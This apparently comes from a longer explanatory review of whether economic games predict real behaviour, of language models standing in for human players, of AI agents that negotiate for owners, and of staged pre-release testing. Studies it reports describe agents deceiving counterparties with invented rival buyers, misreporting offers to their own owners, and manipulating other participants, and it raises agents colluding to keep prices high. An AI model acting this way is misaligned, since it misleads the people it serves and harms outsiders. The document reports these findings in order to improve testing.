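Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 volunteers, mostly current and former students of the University of London, for three sessions in one week. In the first session, the volunteers reported how often they had helped people or given money in the past. In the second, they played seven games once each, including a four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2. At the end of the third session, which was about something else, the experimenters paid each person £30 in notes and coins. As each person left, a research assistant approached them with one of five requests.

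| Request | People asked | Share who helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The researchers correlated eight decisions from the games with the response to each request, and with donations in the last three situations combined. Of these 48 correlations, one was statistically significant. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce two or three. Most choices in one game correlated with choices in the others, so the games did measure something consistent. People who contributed more in the public goods game reported more good deeds in the past, but this correlation was no higher than 0.2.

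With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. The combined donations came from up to 180 people and showed no relationship either. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that in a later meta-analysis by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 39.7 per cent of the correlations were significant and the average correlation was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 means that choices in the game account for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour outside it. The true figure may be lower, since researchers publish positive results more readily than null ones.

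The best evidence that laboratory behavior does carry over comes from people who face a similar dilemma in daily life. *Cooperative Behavior and Common Pool Resources* studied members of community forest groups in Nepal. Those who contributed more in a public goods experiment were more likely to have planted trees in the community forest in the previous month and spent more time monitoring it. In Ethiopia, forest groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully.

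Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a game predicts real-life behavior better when it more closely resembles the real situation. In their experiments, students decided how much of about €5 to give away, and a few days later a charity collector approached them on campus. The researchers made the game more like this encounter step by step.

| Version of the game | Correlation with the campus donation |
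|---|---|
| Give to another student | 0.21 |
| Give to a charity | about 0.18 |
| Give to a charity from money earned in a task | about 0.58 |
| The same, handed to a collector in person | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement in prediction came when the students gave money they had earned. The last version of the game is so close to the campus encounter that the two partly measure the same act. The added realism did not help predict who would later look at information about volunteering. A game can therefore predict behaviour in one setting quite well without measuring a general tendency to cooperate. The comparison of physical and virtual cars also suggested that an experiment about driving should resemble driving.

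Economists have not agreed on what behaviour social preference games should predict outside the laboratory. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found references to 46 field settings, from tipping to military action. With so many settings to choose from, a researcher can dismiss a failed prediction as a test of the wrong setting and explain a successful one after seeing the result.

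All this evidence is about whether people who are generous in a game are also generous elsewhere. The experiments on the machine penalty measure something different, which is how a change of partner affects people on average. Suppose everyone gives machines two units less than they give people, both in the laboratory and outside it, but who is generous varies from day to day. The correlation between individuals' choices in the two settings would be close to zero, yet the machine penalty would carry over completely. The low correlations are therefore a bigger problem for predicting what a particular person will do than for predicting the effect of a label or a strategy. However, none of the correlation studies involved machines, and the traffic data, the nearest thing to a field test of the penalty, are mixed.

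### Whether language models can stand in for people

Testing an agent with thousands of people is slow and expensive, so developers have good reason to want simulated people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can substitute for real ones. The study repeated an earlier experiment, in which more than 600 people on a network played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours, with a language-model agent in each person's place. Nine open models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers continued with the closest match, a version of Llama 4. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

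The simulated players matched individual behaviour less well. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average and the simulated players in 29 per cent. The standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for the simulated players. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, about 9 per cent of people would cooperate in more than 60 per cent of rounds, and almost none of the simulated players would. An agent tested on the simulated players would almost never meet one as trusting as the people it could most easily exploit.

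The simulated players on the grid also responded to their neighbours differently from people. After a simulated player had defected, having more cooperative neighbours changed its next move in the opposite direction from the human pattern. Replacing a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random brought some measures closer to the human data but did not correct this. An agent that relies on conditional cooperation depends on these responses, so it could pass a test with simulated players and still fail with people. The match in average cooperation is also limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the researchers chose the model because it produced that match.

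Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found the opposite error. They had five small open models play 100 rounds and compared the results with existing data on people. People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing. With changing partners, several models cooperated in more than 80 per cent of rounds. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation rate dropped only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

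The exact figures deserve little weight because Gao and Raffo left repeat runs to future work. Their "changing partner" was also an agent without memory rather than a succession of different players. Still, simulated people cooperated too little in one of the two experiments and too much in the other, so a developer cannot correct the results by adjusting them all in one direction.

Language models can match people's overall results in a game while playing it differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people and language models achieved similar overall gains in a bargaining game, but people made strategic concessions out of fairness, while the models accepted most offers. An agent trained with such models could learn to make offers that people would refuse.

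A different approach is to write human biases into the simulated player explicitly. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated two-by-two games between learners that maximise expected reward and players that follow prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice. According to this theory, people judge an outcome o against a reference point r, such as what they are used to getting. With typical values from experiments, the outcome is worth

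(o − r)^0.88 if o is at least r, and −2.25 (r − o)^0.88 if it is less.

Losses therefore weigh more than equal gains. The theory also says that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows how this bias could help to keep cooperation going but make it harder to start. For a person used to mutual cooperation, r is 30. A single defection brings 7 extra points, worth 5.5 under the formula, and a round of punishment takes away 13 points, worth −21.5. Leaving aside the distortion of probabilities, one round of punishment deters this person when the chance of another round is above 0.26, compared with 0.54 for someone who simply counts points. For a person used to mutual defection, r is 17. Mutual cooperation then counts as a gain of 9.6, but being the only cooperator counts as a loss of 27.

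The simulations assume that prospect theory captures the relevant difference between people and machines. Some of the simulated humans know all the payoffs in advance and others learn them by Q-learning, but none has a sense of fairness or guilt, or cares whether the partner is a machine. Experiments with real people suggest that all three matter. Waldner and colleagues describe their work as an early framework for comparing preferences, not a predictive model of how humans and AI behave.

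### How a deployed agent learns

In the simulations of opponent shaping, each learner changed its parameters in response to games with one partner. For a language-model agent in public use, the developer typically trains a model, fixes its parameters and runs a very large number of copies. During a conversation, each copy adapts only through its context, which contains its instructions, the messages so far and sometimes notes from earlier conversations. Users can affect the parameters later if the developer trains the next version on records of their conversations or their ratings. That version then replaces the old one, changing the behaviour of all the copies at once.

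A deployed agent with many users may learn little from any one of them. In Coins, the selfish learner had a single partner, so every punishment entered its training. If a million people deal with an agent and one of them refuses its unfair offers, that refusal makes up at most about a millionth of the evidence for the next version. If 300,000 people refused, the developer might well change the agent. But teaching the agent to be fair is then a social dilemma among its users, because each person who refuses gives up a deal today, while every later user shares the benefit.

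An average over training runs can also hide the risk of deploying the same parameters everywhere. Two of the eight training runs of Piche and colleagues produced greedy behaviour. If eight companies each deployed an agent from a different run, a customer choosing a company at random would have a one in four chance of meeting a greedy agent, and could then switch to another company. If one company picked a run at random and deployed it everywhere, there would be the same one in four chance that all its customers met a greedy agent, and they could not switch to a different one within the company's service. The company could test the runs before choosing, but only for faults that it thought to look for.

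*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes a similar risk in procurement. Automated agents let a firm bargain with suppliers it could not afford to negotiate with individually, so both the gains and any systematic errors recur across many transactions. However, when the agents are updated centrally, a single correction reaches every copy.

An update can also make what people have learned about an agent out of date. A supplier may learn over several months that a customer's agent reciprocates, then face a new version that does not. Affonso's results suggest that such changes can be large. Laboratory experiments do not capture this problem because the program stays the same throughout, or changes only by learning from the game. They also do not capture how one version affects the training data for the next. If customers become wary of an agent, its successor will train on conversations with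 wary customers.

It is unclear whether learning from many partners at once helps or hinders cooperation. Weis and colleagues got cooperation only with a varied pool of partners, whereas the Q-learners of Kasberger and colleagues mostly stopped cooperating when they switched partners during training. The two kinds of learner were very different, and neither resembles a large model that a company retrains on records from the public.

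### Agents that act for someone

Dvorak and colleagues showed that people treat a machine worse even when a real person receives its winnings. When both sides have agents, the quality of the agents also matters. The best-documented trial with real owners and real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, let the company's model Claude buy and sell belongings for them in an office marketplace. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then made deals without asking their owners for approval.

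Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one led to real exchanges. In that version, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. In two of the other versions, each participant had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

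People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates are somewhat uncertain because the agents chose which deals to pursue, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

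Participants then compared their results from all four markets, without knowing how the markets differed. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave the two models' deals almost identical average ratings, 4.05 and 4.06. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this, because the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred the Opus result. But these participants had far more information than customers usually do. In an ordinary market, someone who sold a bicycle for $38 would never find out that a stronger agent could have got $65.

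The trial's participants were colleagues who had volunteered, the sums were small, and Anthropic made and tested both models. A market with companies on one side and the public on the other could produce larger gaps. The trial also shows how the conditions for safe cooperation can conflict when an agent has an owner. An agent that gets a better price from a weaker one serves its owner well, but the weaker agent's owner gets a worse price. An agent can therefore make many deals and satisfy its owner without treating the other side fairly.

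In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices once Anthropic had allowed for sellers' higher asking prices. *Agentic Interactions* reports that owners had more influence. In its experimental market, people wrote the instructions for buying and selling agents. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained themselves, and the differences were linked to who had written the instructions. A developer who tests an agent with one standard prompt would miss this variation.

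Owners may also choose not to let the agent act alone. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that could advise them, coach them or act for them. Only 19 per cent preferred to have it act for them, while 44 per cent preferred an adviser. Yet the group's total gains rose significantly only when people had access to an AI that could act for them. The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's own in every condition, but people who received them as advice often changed or ignored them. Tests of an agent acting alone could therefore overstate what it achieves when its owner makes the decisions.

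An owner who stays involved may change the agent's conduct too. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent received a written description of what its owner wanted. In others, it could talk to the owner, played by another language model, who also had to approve the deal. With the owner present, the agent's side earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gains were largest in games about a single price or split, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Earnings did not change significantly in the two games where both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently.

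Misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled when an owner was present. One agent, for example, threatened to turn to other buyers although there were none. In 14.3 per cent of games, the agents also misled or pressured their own owners, for instance by reporting an offer of $48 as $52. Misconduct continued when the owner sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", although the extra earnings then disappeared. Misconduct was not correlated with the payoffs, so a test that records only the terms of the deal would not detect it.

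The two conditions differ in more than whether the agent has an owner. An agent with an owner has to ask for information that an agent without one already has in its prompt. The owners were also simulated, so the results may not hold for real ones. Pan and colleagues still identify a plausible gap in testing, which a trial with real owners could check.

### What developers test before release

Negotiation tests usually score agents on how often they reach a deal and how much the deal is worth. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent could close every deal and still fail in all its duties to the person it represents. For example, it might reveal the lowest price that person would accept. These scores also leave out losses to anyone outside the deal.

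Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The cards have mostly covered dangerous capabilities, misuse, and how a model behaves with one user or when working alone on a task, but some include mixed-motive tests. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a test with several agents in which the model had instructions to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. It was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants. The test is useful because owners will often give their agents narrow goals, but it cannot show how people would respond to such an agent or whether they would notice being manipulated or deceived.

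*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, criticises developing and testing systems in isolation when they will soon interact. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion against others. Each needs a different test. Cross-play can reveal miscoordination, and tests between agents with competing owners can reveal conflict. To find collusion, testers have to measure what happens to outsiders, because the colluding agents will appear to be cooperating well. The Foundation also recommends studying how closely such tests match real deployments.

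Staged testing would make that comparison part of the release process. A developer could proceed as follows.

1. Test the agent against programs that its designers have not seen, as the Concordia contest did, and count outsiders' losses as well as the players' gains.
2. Test it with paid volunteers who know that it is a machine, using the tasks and the kinds of instruction expected in deployment.
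3. Run a small market with real owners and goods, and assign versions of the agent at random, as in Project Deal.
4. Release it to a limited number of places, with rules set in advance for when to stop.

Before each stage, the developer would write down what the earlier results predict. If results with simulated people repeatedly predicted how volunteers behaved, and results with volunteers predicted how customers behaved, the earlier, cheaper tests would deserve more trust. If the predictions failed, the developer would find out before the agent was in general use.

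Later stages are also necessary because serious failures may be too rare to appear in a small test. If an agent exploits its partner in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 300 conversations has about a one in four chance of including at least one case, and a test would need about 3,000 conversations to raise that chance to 95 per cent. A million conversations after release would include about 1,000 cases.

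A small release could miss problems that arise only between copies of the agent, such as sellers' programs keeping prices high. If users meet at random, two copies will meet in one encounter in 10,000 when 1 per cent of users have the agent, and in one encounter in four when half of users have it. Such a problem could therefore go unnoticed in the trial and become common afterwards. Releasing the agent to everyone in a few randomly chosen towns or marketplaces would reveal it sooner, because copies would often meet there.
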